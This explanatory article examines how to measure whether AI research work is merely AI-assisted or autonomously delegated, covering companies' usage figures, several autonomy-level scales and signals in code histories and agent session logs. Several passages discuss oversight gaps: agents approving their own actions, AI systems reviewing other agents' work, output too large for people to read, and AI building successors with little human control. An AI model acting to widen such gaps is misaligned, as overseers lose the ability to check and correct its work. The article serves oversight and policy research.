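# Separating AI-assisted from autonomously delegated work in measures of AI use in AI research

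## What usage figures count and what they leave out

AI research and development covers designing, building, training, testing and running AI models, and the engineering that supports this work. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, divides the work into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next). The research institute Epoch AI divides it into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing it, building code and datasets, running the training and tests, analysing the results and communicating them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has adopted these six phases for its own reporting.

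AI companies now use their own models in much of their AI research, and some publish figures on how much. They compute these usage metrics from records of how their staff use AI tools, not from tests of what a model can do. Most published usage metrics are raw counts of lines of code, tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) or hours of running time, regardless of who directed or checked the work.

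### One job, three ways of working

Suppose that a script for training a model crashes a few hours into every run, and an engineer has to fix it.

Inline suggestion tools propose code as an engineer types. For example, an engineer reads the error log, works out that some of the training data is malformed, and opens the right file to add a check. After the engineer types the first few words, the tool suggests the rest of the line, then the next few lines, and the engineer accepts or rejects each suggestion. The AI may well have produced most of the characters, but the engineer set the goal, diagnosed the problem, and checked each piece of code when accepting it.

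In chat-assisted coding, an engineer pastes an error message into a chatbot and asks what could be wrong, and the chatbot lists possible causes. The engineer tries a fix for one, gets a different error, pastes that in, and eventually copies a suggested fix into the script. The AI helps diagnose the error and may write the whole fix, but the engineer decides what to do with every answer and runs every test.

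An agent is an AI system that plans, uses tools and runs code over many steps before it reports back. Given a request such as "this training job keeps dying, find out why and fix it", it reads the logs, guesses at the cause, edits the script and reruns it, perhaps for hours. The engineer chooses little beyond the goal, then decides how much of the work to check. They might read every changed line and repeat the tests, or they might skim the agent's summary and merge the change into the shared codebase.

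Anthropic describes a case in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time, isolated an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic thinks it would normally have taken two to three days.

Assisted work is work that a person directs step by step with help from AI, while delegated work is work that AI carries out largely by itself from a high-level request. Work done with an agent can be either kind. An engineer who stops an agent every few minutes to redirect it is doing assisted work. People often intervene in agent tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, over about six months, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved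 at least one intervention (a correction, redirection or takeover by a person).

In Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the difference between fully delegating a task and "batting the ball back and forth" subtle and still emerging. Anthropic's count at the time, which covered Claude users in general, not AI researchers specifically, classed 57% of use as augmentation, where AI works with a person, and 43% as automation, where AI performs the task directly. Two categories are crude for work that falls between them, and later scales such as Epoch AI's automation levels have six steps.

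### Automation and acceleration

Delegation is relevant to two quantities that people easily confuse. Research automation is the extent to which AI, rather than people, does the work of AI research and development. Research acceleration is how much faster AI progresses than it would without AI help.

Acceleration can rise without anyone fully delegating a task, if AI helps every researcher get unstuck sooner. Automation can also rise without much acceleration. If coding takes 30% of a project's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the other 70% remains, so the project goes only about 1.4 times as fast. Amdahl's law describes this limit, and Anthropic reports running into it, with human review becoming a new bottleneck as more code moves through the organisation.

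The best evidence that AI can speed up research without doing it autonomously comes from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, which examined Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026. According to a summary by Globaia, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have been surprising. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for around 80% of the speedup. Most of AI's contribution came from helping researchers, and AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had already objected that an earlier Anthropic risk assessment overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration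 before full automation.

Estimates differ on how much faster individuals must work to speed up the whole field. Anthropic has estimated that doubling overall progress through staff productivity would take an uplift about ten times larger than the one it observes. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, interprets this as about a 40-fold speedup of people's work. It calls that hard to believe and guesses that about a fivefold speedup would be enough. Because these estimates are so far apart, nobody can infer the pace of AI progress from output per engineer with much confidence.

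### The published volumes

The most quoted figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI. The later Anthropic numbers in Montoro's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) come from the prospectus for the company's stock-market listing. OpenAI's later number comes from a November post cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) for the safety organisation Apollo Research.

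| Measure | Period | Value | Baseline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's merged code written by Claude | Before February 2025 | Low single digits (%) | None | Anthropic |
| Same | May 2026 | Over 80% | None | Anthropic |
| Share of Anthropic's code written by Claude | September 2026 | Over 90% | None | Montoro |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | Second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | 2024 | Anthropic |
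| Code contributed per Anthropic engineer per day | Third quarter of 2026 | Over 45 times | 2024 | Montoro |
| OpenAI agent-workdays per human workday | Mid-August 2026 | 3.1 | None | OpenAI |
| Same | Reported November 2026 | 5.7 | None | Pistillo and colleagues |

The share of code written by AI depends heavily on which code is counted. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI was already writing 90% of the company's code, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the share of merged lines nearer 50%. Its estimate came closer to 90% only when it included all useful code, even scripts that are run once and thrown away. Anthropic's own June report makes the same distinction. Its figure of over 80% covers lines merged into production, while the 90% that its leaders had mentioned in public included scripts and experimental code. By November,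 as Pistillo and colleagues note, the share of merged code had also passed 90%. Google's comparable figure is 75%, up from 25% in October 2024, according to TechSpot, but Google may not count code the same way Anthropic does.

The baseline for code per engineer is also inconsistent. The introduction of Anthropic's report compares code per quarter with 2021–2025, while the body compares code per day with 2024. The report shows output per engineer flat through 2024 and rising in 2025, so the 2021–2025 average is higher than the 2024 level, and the multiple cannot be exactly 8 against both. This discrepancy is small compared with the jump from 8 times to over 45 times in one quarter. Output per engineer may really have grown more than fivefold between spring and summer, or the prospectus may count something broader than merged lines. Outsiders cannot tell which, because, as Montoro points out,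 the company does not specify what counts as a contribution.

OpenAI measures agent use in agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of agent running time. A figure of 3.1 agent-workdays therefore means 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human workday, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. The count includes agents running side by side and the subagents that other agents launch. It is also a total for the whole research organisation, where use is very uneven. In mid-August the median researcher was using a little over $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Token counts have climbed even more steeply, with median use in the research department in June 2026 at 56 times that of the previous November, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*.

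### Where the volumes stop being informative

The share of Anthropic's code written by Claude is already close to its maximum of 100%. At 80%, Claude writes 4 lines for every line from elsewhere. At 90% it writes 9, and at 99% it writes 99. Changes that would once have moved the share a lot now move it by only a few points, and once it reaches 100% it can't show any further increase. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that the usual volume metrics are already saturated or soon will be.

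The remaining 10 or 20% includes code that people did not write by hand. If the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code as in 2024, and Claude wrote a little over 80% of it, the rest is up to 1.6 times everything an engineer merged in 2024. People are unlikely to be typing more code than they did before, and one employee whom Anthropic quotes had written none for about five months. The likely explanation, which Anthropic gives in a footnote, is that its records miss some of Claude's lines and that the remainder includes code that other software generates automatically.

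Agent-workdays have no upper limit, but they inflate easily. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, in which about 10,000 coordinated agents ran for 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, the project used 110,000 agent-workdays. These are not equivalent to 110,000 days of a mathematician's work, and a few such projects inside a research organisation could outweigh everything else in the ratio.

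Neither kind of figure shows how much people directed the work. Two teams of the same size could each merge 10,000 lines in a week, 95% of them AI-written. The engineers on one team might specify every function, read every line and send half of it back, while those on the other hand over a page of goals on Monday and merge whatever passes the automatic tests by Friday. Both teams would have the same share of AI-written code and the same amount of code per engineer. Measures of volume can also miss the most heavily delegated work. In the case of the crashing training jobs, Claude did days' worth of investigation almost alone, but the outcome depended on a single flag, which adds almost nothing to a count of lines. Anthropic also tried grading its work by autonomy and found that Claude led 26% of research and development in August 2026, a far lower figure than Claude's share of the code.

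Readers guess at what a usage figure leaves out. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) traced a widely shared post that misreported 80% of code as 80% of engineers, all supposedly "moved to agents". The original figure described what a team had produced, not how many people had changed the way they worked.

The companies acknowledge these limits more openly than the people who repeat their numbers. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity over quality and that its eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In its March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI, and the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports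 that, according to the company's August risk report, Claude was writing a "large majority" of merged code, but Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. OpenAI says counts of code are relatively easy to gather but hard to interpret because their relation to research progress is uncertain, and it expects overall progress to lag behind them. It adds that experiments per researcher have risen along with agent use, but that available computing power has also grown a great deal.

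### Why outsiders want the distinction

Governments are considering the use of AI inside AI companies as a warning sign of automated research, but a measure that stays near its maximum is of little use as a warning. Pistillo and colleagues argue that officials cannot prepare for AI systems that build their successors with little human control, or carry out plans to slow such work, if each company chooses what to disclose, when to disclose it and how to measure it. California's Government Operations Agency has recommended mandatory reporting of how autonomously AI does the work, and OpenAI itself thinks that companies should have to track their progress publicly. The matter became more pressing in early November 2026, when Anthropic announced that it was close to its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress, as reported in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de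 Anthropic* (2026). That threshold concerns acceleration, so a government that wants to know whether people still direct and check the work also needs a measure of delegation. The share of code written by Claude, 90% in the article's headline, would be the same whether or not people still did so.

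## Scales that grade how much of the work the AI does

Measuring delegation requires judging how much of each piece of work AI did by itself. Autonomy comes in degrees, so researchers usually divide it into numbered levels and describe each level in a sentence or two.

### Ten levels for undersea vehicles

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out ten levels of automation that later authors still use as a reference. They were studying how people remotely control undersea vehicles and the vehicles' mechanical arms and sensors. At level 1, a person makes every decision and carries it out. At the middle levels, the computer recommends an action, acts if the person approves, or acts unless the person steps in. At level 10, the computer does the whole job and decides whether to tell the person.

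A single scale like this combines several activities. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions, each with its own range from fully manual to fully automatic: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The model was meant to help designers decide which functions of a system to automate and how far.

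To fix the training script that keeps crashing, one engineer might have an agent collect the logs and find the cause, after which the engineer chooses a fix and types it in by hand. Another might find the cause alone, then have an agent write, test and install the fix. Four grades are useful here because the two jobs look like opposites, whereas a single grade would put both somewhere in the middle.

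Most scales still use one grade. In a 2020 paper posted by STS Roundtable, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects that a single scale only represents situations in which more automation means less human control. An agent that runs unattended all night is highly automated, but an engineer who can read every command and stop it at any moment still has a fair amount of control. Sheridan was also uneasy about how people used the ten levels, and remarked in 2000 that they had taken the descriptions more seriously than expected.

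### Epoch AI's task list and rubric

The most detailed scale for AI research comes from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho in Epoch AI's newsletter. O\*NET is a database of about 1,000 jobs in the US economy and the tasks in each. Economists use it to estimate how AI might affect work, but its tasks are too broad to track AI research. The first task listed for the closest job, "Computer and Information Research Scientists", is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, which could describe almost anything an AI engineer does.

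Denain, Kwon and Ho drew up their own list of more than sixty tasks from a literature review and brainstorming. Their categories are Epoch AI's six phases of research, which Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Each category has subcategories. Run, for example, has three:

- monitoring runs, which means watching training and tests in progress, catching problems and getting the run back on course
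- keeping large computing clusters healthy, busy and quick to recover
- keeping the systems that serve models to users stable and fast

They split a task if its parts seemed likely to become automated at very different times. They also made finer divisions where the work depends on research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe, because people disagree about such tasks. They considered arranging the list by stage of training instead, but tasks like writing code for experiments would then have appeared several times.

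They then gave each task an automation level from 0 to 5 (AL0 to AL5), based on how much they thought current AI automates it.

| Level | Name | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | AI contributes nothing. |
| AL1 | Marginal | AI is handy now and then for looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text, but the same people do the work in the same way. |
| AL2 | Assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task to a meaningful degree. A person does most of the driving and reviews everything. |
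| AL3 | Collaborates | AI does large chunks while a person directs it closely, makes the decisions and puts the pieces together. |
| AL4 | Leads | AI completes most of the task from start to finish after a high-level request. A person supervises, corrects its course and approves the results. |
| AL5 | Autonomous | AI does the task from start to finish with little or no human involvement. |

The scale's lower levels mostly describe how useful AI is, while the upper levels describe how little work is left for people. A tool that halves the time a task takes is still at AL2 if a person directs the work and reviews all of it. Research acceleration can therefore be large at AL2, so the rating is a poor guide to it.

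The criteria also leave out who chose the task, but Epoch AI's list has a separate category for choosing what to work on. If agents ran every training job unaided but people picked all the jobs, many Run tasks would be at AL5 while the Decide tasks stayed near the bottom. An average over the whole list would hide this difference, so the ratings are more informative task by task.

The three authors call their ratings "quite subjective" and suggest that internal benchmarks could improve them. According to a notice above the post, the views are their own and not necessarily those of Epoch AI as a whole. The authors also warn that the list is based on how people do research today. AI systems may not need to write a memo summarising their results if they can share them another way, and they may make progress in ways that look nothing like current research. In that case, AI could take over much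 of the field without completing the list.

### Who starts, decides, executes and checks

Other groups have made scales for different purposes. The ZGCM Team, from two institutes in Zhongguancun, China, trained a small open model with a lot of help from agents. Its report, *ZGCM-1* (2026), grades those agents' autonomy in 11 kinds of work on a scale from L1 to L5. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems for scientific research, uses levels L0 to L4 to grade the whole process, from reading the literature to reporting results. *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) grades each member of a team of people and AI agents from AL0 to AL4.

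That last set of labels has different meanings in Epoch AI's scale, so "AL4" in a company report is ambiguous unless the report names the scale. In Hasan and colleagues' scale, an AI at AL2 carries out whole assigned tasks, whereas at Epoch AI's AL2 it only helps with parts of a task. Hasan and colleagues' AL4 is the top level, where an AI can start new work and reorganise the team, but at Epoch AI's AL4 a person still approves the results.

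| Scale | What gets a grade | Who starts the work | Who decides along the way | Who executes | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, AL0–AL5 | One task | Not part of the grade | A person up to AL3 | AI does large parts at AL3 and most from AL4 | A person up to AL4 |
| *ZGCM-1*, L1–L5 | One kind of work | AI sets objectives only at L5 | AI handles routine matters at L3 and nearly everything from L4 | AI from L2 | A person approves consequential decisions at L3 |
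| *AutoResearch AI*, L0–L4 | A whole research process | AI finds its own problems at L4 | AI leads from L3 | AI does substantial parts from L2 | A person checks routinely up to L2 and handles exceptions at L3 |
| Hasan and colleagues, AL0–AL4 | One team member in one situation | AI can start subtasks at AL3 and new tasks at AL4 | AI divides up the work from AL3 | AI from AL2 | A person approves critical decisions at AL3 and oversees at AL4 |

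The scales disagree about what full autonomy involves. In the ZGCM Team's criteria for running experiments, an AI at L4 plans, runs, troubleshoots and analyses successive experiments within the goals and budget that people set. At L5, it also comes up with the research questions and uses its results to decide what to investigate next. An AI that did everything except choose the question could be at AL5 on Epoch AI's scale but only L4 on the ZGCM Team's. The L5 criterion is closer to what most people would call automated research, because a lab still depends on people if they choose the questions, even if its agents work flawlessly.

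*AutoResearch AI* gives more weight to human checking. An AI moves from L2 to L3 when ordinary progress no longer depends on people routinely verifying its work, and linking more steps together isn't enough. For example, the survey places The AI Scientist, a system that generates ideas, writes code, runs experiments and drafts a paper, at L2 because researchers still have to judge whether its results are valid and new. Epoch AI's rubric is more lenient, because a task can be AL4 even if a person approves every result.

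Hasan and colleagues define five levels by which of four permissions an AI has: to carry out a task, break it into subtasks, start new tasks, and change how the team works. The levels use only four of the 16 possible combinations, since an AI at AL0 or AL1 has none of the permissions. A coding agent that plans its own steps but can't start a new job unless asked doesn't exactly fit any level. AL3 comes closest, since it lets the agent start subtasks within an assigned job.

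Even execution is hard to grade. The ZGCM Team notes that ordinary automation can produce L2 behaviour, in which a system carries out a workflow that people specified in advance. For example, labs had scripts that restarted failed jobs long before they had agents. A company that counted all such work as AI work would report a lot of automation that has nothing to do with recent models, so the grade should depend on what the agent itself contributed.

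Hasan and colleagues also match their levels to Sheridan and Verplank's. Their AL2 corresponds to levels 5 and 6 of the older scale, and their AL3 to levels 6 and 7. Because both include level 6, converting a grade from one scale to the other requires going back to the work being graded.

### Capable, permitted and exercised autonomy

A level on these scales can refer to capable, permitted, or exercised autonomy. Capable autonomy is the most a model could do by itself if people let it. Permitted autonomy is the most its access rights and the company's rules allow it to do by itself. Exercised autonomy is how much it did by itself in a given task.

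Suppose a model can diagnose and restart failed training runs without help, which is AL5. The company requires an engineer to approve each restart, so the model is allowed to work only at AL4. On one run, an engineer new to the system goes through the logs with the model and tells it what to try at each step, so the work on that run is at AL3. All three grades are correct, and a report that gave only one without saying which would mislead readers.

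They also change for different reasons. A better model raises capable autonomy immediately, even if nobody changes how they work for another month. After a serious accident, a company might bring back approvals it had dropped, which would lower permitted autonomy even though the model was the same. Exercised autonomy also depends on habit and trust, and people sometimes hand over more than a model can manage. An agent that runs unsupervised overnight has worked autonomously even if it produces nothing usable. Similarly, the ZGCM Team says its levels describe autonomy, not productivity or the quality of the results.

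Published scales often mix the autonomy an AI exercises, what it is capable of, and what it is allowed to do without approval. Denain, Kwon and Ho rate how much AI currently automates each task, which sounds like exercised autonomy. Later in the same post, they hope the ratings will help show what AI can and can't automate, which is capability. The ZGCM Team set out to assess how much responsibility agents can take on, but several of its criteria describe approval rules. In deployment, for instance, an agent is at L3 if a person has to approve full releases. A lab that always requires this approval could keep a very capable agent at L3 indefinitely.

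Hasan and colleagues are more careful to separate an AI's autonomy level from its abilities and the rules that constrain it. The level depends on the task, the setting and how the team works together, so the same agent can have one level when it drafts a prototype and another when it works on a heavily regulated product. However, the level still records what the agent has authority to do, and an agent with broad authority may spend all day following detailed instructions.

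Usage metrics come from records of work, so they can capture only exercised autonomy. Tests of models better measure capable autonomy, and a company's access rules show what it permits. If exercised autonomy is far below both capable and permitted autonomy, a company could quickly delegate much more without training a new model or changing a rule. Governments that want early warning would need to know about that gap.

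### Why the tool does not fix the level

Inline suggestions usually belong at AL2 on Epoch AI's scale because the engineer drives the work and reviews everything. If the suggestions only save a little typing, AL1 is more accurate.

Chat-assisted coding covers a wider range of levels. Asking a chatbot what an error message means is AL1, and getting substantial help with the diagnosis is AL2. If the chatbot writes most of the fix in pieces that the engineer tests and puts together, the work is AL3.

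Agent tasks vary the most, and the same software could be used at AL3, AL4 or AL5. An agent that an engineer corrects every few minutes is probably at AL3, since it does large chunks of the work under close direction. If the engineer hands over the problem, leaves, and comes back to approve the fix, the work is at AL4. If an automatic alert launches the agent and the fix takes effect before anyone looks at it, the work is at AL5.

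*The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026), a guide to using AI in mathematics and machine learning, ties its levels more closely to tools. Level 0 is research without AI. Chatbots are consultants at Level 1, editor plugins are typists at Level 2, and coding agents are collaborators at Level 3. At Level 4, an agent is a research associate that runs its own series of experiments.

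Tying levels to tools makes the scale easy to use, but it puts chatbots below editor plugins because chatbots advise and plugins write. A chatbot that writes an entire fix has done more of the task than a plugin that finishes a line. The tool also doesn't distinguish Level 3 from Level 4, since both use the same coding agents. Zimmer and colleagues move from Level 3 to Level 4 by giving the agent a research plan and a set of written rules, so that it doesn't wait for a person between experiments. Their longest autonomous session lasted over 20 hours. A log that recorded only the tool's name would not distinguish that session from an afternoon of constant back-and-forth with a person.

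### The boundary between AL3 and AL4

Delegated work begins at AL4 on Epoch AI's scale. Any figure for how much AI research is done by AI, such as the one in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, depends heavily on where raters put a boundary like this.

From AL3 to AL4, AI's share of the work goes from large chunks to most of the task, and the person's direction goes from close to high-level. These don't always change together. If an agent writes and runs everything while an engineer dictates each step, the work fits AL4 by share and AL3 by direction. A measure of delegation should classify such cases by direction, because raw volume already reflects AI's share of the output.

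Direction is harder to judge, though, because people correct the AI at both levels. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to find out why a training job keeps failing, and the agent works on it for six hours. The engineer checks on it twice, and one of those times tells it to stop investigating the network and look at the data. The agent finds malformed records, repairs them and tests the result. The engineer reads and approves the fix before the job restarts.

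This would be AL4 on Epoch AI's scale, because the request was high-level and AL4 allows both correction and approval. It would also be Level 4 for Zimmer and colleagues, who treat occasional human correction as a normal part of that level rather than a return to Level 3. The ZGCM Team's criteria point to L3 if the restart counts as a consequential decision, because a person had to approve it. Hasan and colleagues' AL3 fits for much the same reason. *AutoResearch AI* grades whole research projects, but a project run entirely this way would be L2, because a person verified the work before accepting it.

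If the engineer had looked in every ten minutes and redirected the agent each time, Epoch AI's grade would drop to AL3. The level changes somewhere between two visits and 36 in six hours, but the rubric has no exact threshold. A company could choose one, but two corrections could be trivial or could supply the idea that solved the problem. Here the engineer pointed the agent towards the data, which may have been the hardest part of the diagnosis.

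Zimmer and colleagues' scale suggests the simpler test of whether the agent waits for a person before starting the next step. Raters can observe waiting more easily than they can judge how closely someone directed the agent. The test still misclassifies an agent that never waits but whose user keeps interrupting it, so raters would also have to count interruptions.

### Mixed tasks and unequal steps

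Many tasks involve more than one level. Within a single experiment, a researcher may choose the settings by hand, have an agent write the code unsupervised, and then interpret the results with a chatbot. Zimmer and colleagues expect people to use different levels within one project, and note that even a highly autonomous system can pass subtasks to less autonomous components. The level can also change over time, for example when a researcher discusses the work closely with an AI for an hour and then leaves it to work unattended overnight.

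Splitting tasks more finely helps, and Epoch AI's rule of separating parts that AI may automate at different times is sensible. But more than sixty tasks are already a lot to rate, and each division adds work. Raters also need to avoid giving a whole task the grade of its most impressive part. The ZGCM Team warns that autonomy in a narrow subtask doesn't mean the same autonomy across a whole category. For example, an agent that restarts crashed runs on its own hasn't taken over experimentation if people still design all the experiments.

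Raters may disagree even when they know the work well and have written criteria for each kind of work. The ZGCM-1 team provided such criteria, but nine people who had helped build ZGCM-1 gave its evaluation work grades ranging from L1 to L4. They may have had different parts of the job in mind, or different experiences with the same agents.

The rubric also orders the levels by autonomy but doesn't define how far apart they are. Going from AL1 to AL2 might save a researcher an hour a day, while going from AL3 to AL4 might let the same researcher leave ten agents running overnight. Numbering the levels 0, 1, 2, 3, 10 and 50 would fit Epoch AI's descriptions as well as numbering them 0 to 5. The ZGCM Team therefore tells readers not to put weight on small differences between its average ratings. Anyone who turns the levels into autonomy weights has to get the distances from somewhere else.

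## Reading the degree of autonomy from tool logs and code records

A company cannot watch every engineer at work, so to grade AI's autonomy across all of its AI research, it has to rely on records that its systems already keep. The codebase's history shows which account changed which lines, which helps establish whether AI wrote them. The AI tools' session logs record what people typed, what the AI did next and how long each step took, so they are better evidence of how closely a person directed the work.

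### Attributing code to AI

Tools that make inline suggestions can count the characters in each suggestion when an engineer accepts it, but the count doesn't reflect later edits unless the tool checks again. If an engineer accepts ten lines and then deletes eight, all ten still count toward the total.

Programmers save their changes in batches called commits, each with a short note, and a coding agent can label a commit by adding a line to the note that names the agent as a co-author. These labels are easy to count, but each one applies to the whole commit. If an agent writes 20 lines and an engineer writes 180, the commit has the same label as one that the agent wrote alone. Engineers can also switch the labels off, and combining several commits into one before merging may remove the label or extend it to lines that people wrote.

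A more detailed method is to store every edit that agents make and later search the merged code for the same lines. The result depends on how closely the lines have to match. If an agent writes 100 lines and an engineer renames a variable that appears in 30 of them, exact matching credits the AI with only 70. Looser matching recovers the other 30, but it also credits the AI with common lines that people typed. Even a formatting program can break exact matches throughout a file by changing only the spacing.

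AI-written code is hardest to trace when it comes from a chat. When an engineer copies a function from a browser chatbot, the code history lists the engineer as its author. The company can correct this only if it keeps the chat logs and searches them, and the search may still fail if the engineer retyped the answer with changes. The history can also attribute code that a person wrote years ago to an agent, if the agent moved the file.

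These errors affect comparisons between AI-written and hand-written code as well as the headline share of AI-written code. In October 2026, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues studied Anthropic's workforce in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. According to Park (2026), in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a Korean summary of the report, they compared agent-written and hand-written code that the same person had committed in the same month and directory, and found no difference in how often people later deleted or reverted it. The design is sensible, but it relies on accurate labels. If some agent-written code is mislabeled as hand-written, the two groups will look more alike than they are.

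Even perfect attribution would be little help in measuring autonomy, because the code history records the agent's contribution in the same way whether an engineer dictated a function almost word for word or never knew it was needed.

### Signals in a session log

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the most detailed public attempt to measure autonomy from logs. It draws on Claude Code, the company's coding agent, where the researchers could follow whole sessions, and on the public API, through which other companies build Claude into their own products. The researchers could not reliably link API requests into sessions, so they studied individual tool calls, which are single actions by an agent, such as reading a file or running a command. Both sources mostly cover ordinary customers, not AI researchers, and the data end in early 2026, so the study is now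 more useful for its methods than for the levels of autonomy it reports.

A tool's name is the easiest signal to collect, but it doesn't show whether an agent was closely directed or left unattended. Logs can also record whether a session was interactive, with a person at the keyboard, or launched by a script or timer. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) studied about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions and acknowledged that other use, which it didn't cover, was a substantial share of activity. The missing sessions probably include much of the most heavily delegated work, but they also include sessions in which a person decided every step in advance, such as a script that uses a model to summarise test results every night.

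The time between human messages comes closer to measuring independence. In the February study, Anthropic timed each turn, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and had barely changed in months, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which combines Claude Code logs with GitHub records, also focuses on the longest turns.

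Turn length increased smoothly, without a jump at each new model release. Anthropic therefore suspects that people were learning to trust models that could already do more alone, which would mean exercised autonomy lagged behind capable autonomy. This explanation is plausible, but other factors also affect turn length. It rises when people attempt harder tasks and falls when a model gets faster, and one of Anthropic's settings makes the same model produce output 2.5 times as fast. A growing user base also changes the average, because beginners hand over less. If a model's speed doubled and nobody changed how they worked, turn length would fall, which would look like a drop in autonomy.

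Counting tool calls per human message avoids the problem of speed. In the June study, Anthropic found that a typical session had about four turns, and each prompt set off around 10 actions on average and sometimes more than 100. Claude took more actions per turn when people left more to it. It took about eight when users made over 80% of the decisions about how to carry out the work, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the decisions about what to do.

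That relationship is in the expected direction, but expertise has a larger effect. A prompt from someone the study rated a novice at the task led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while one from an expert led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Experts may trust the agent more, but they may also give it more precise instructions that take longer to carry out. An engineer who specifies 12 steps and gets 12 actions has delegated very little. The count also depends on how the agent carries out the work, because one agent may edit ten files in ten calls while another edits them all in one call with a short script.

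Interventions are stronger evidence of human direction than message counts, and OpenAI also reports them. Anthropic reports that, among its staff, the average number of interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Claude's success rate on the hardest category of tasks doubled over the same period. This makes the fall stronger evidence of growing autonomy, because people might also intervene less if they had given up on the results.

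Even so, not every interruption is an attempt to direct the work. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause and found that in 32% the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help to continue alone. When Claude itself stopped, it did so to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and to request a password or other access in 12%. A count of human messages doesn't distinguish between the replies to these requests, although choosing an approach may set the direction of the whole project and typing a password does not.

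A lack of messages is even harder to interpret. A person who sends none for an hour may be following every step or may be away from the computer. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, cites an estimate from Wilmers and colleagues' report that reading one week of agent output would take 424 hours in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. At that volume, nobody can assume that an engineer who sends no messages has read the agent's output and agreed with it.

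Most coding agents can ask permission before each action or go ahead without asking. In the February study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude approve all of its own actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so more automatic approval does not necessarily mean less supervision. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

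The approval setting therefore mostly records how much autonomy users permitted. Part of the rise may reflect people turning off prompts they found annoying, since Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default. Manual approval doesn't prove supervision either, because someone can press "yes" forty times in two minutes without examining many of the actions.

### Agents that start other agents

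All of these signals become less reliable when an agent starts subagents, other agents that each do part of the job. Running several subagents in parallel shortens the turn but increases the total amount of AI work. The subagents' logs may also contain no human messages, even if a person is redirecting the main agent every few minutes.

The number of subagents is informative, especially when combined with who launched them. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a scale of orchestration that runs from a single agent, to several agents working in separate copies of the code, to a coordinating agent that takes jobs from a queue while people step in only when something fails. Ten agents belong near the top of this scale if a coordinator started them from the queue, but in the middle if a person started them one by one.

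*My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting* (Blahunka, 2026) describes a night of work, recorded in November, in which one Claude Code session managed the development of a phone app. It started a new agent for each feature, approved the agent's plan, had two other AI systems review the result and then merged it. The agents completed 11 features this way. Each feature agent's log contains an approved plan and two reviews, which could be mistaken for close human supervision, but AI systems gave the approval and did the reviews. Researchers can use logged messages to grade autonomy only if the log records which ones came from a person.

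People can also direct a session without sending it any messages. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that the share of interactive sessions Anthropic employees spent managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. Managing agents includes writing instructions and plans for other agents to follow. An engineer might spend a morning writing rules that fifty later sessions load automatically, and each of those sessions would then look more independent than it was.

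The session may not remain a useful unit of measurement. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that run indefinitely and decide when to act across many sessions. If one of them starts an experiment in response to a request a person made three weeks earlier, that day's log contains no request. A grader would have to trace the work back to whoever initiated it.

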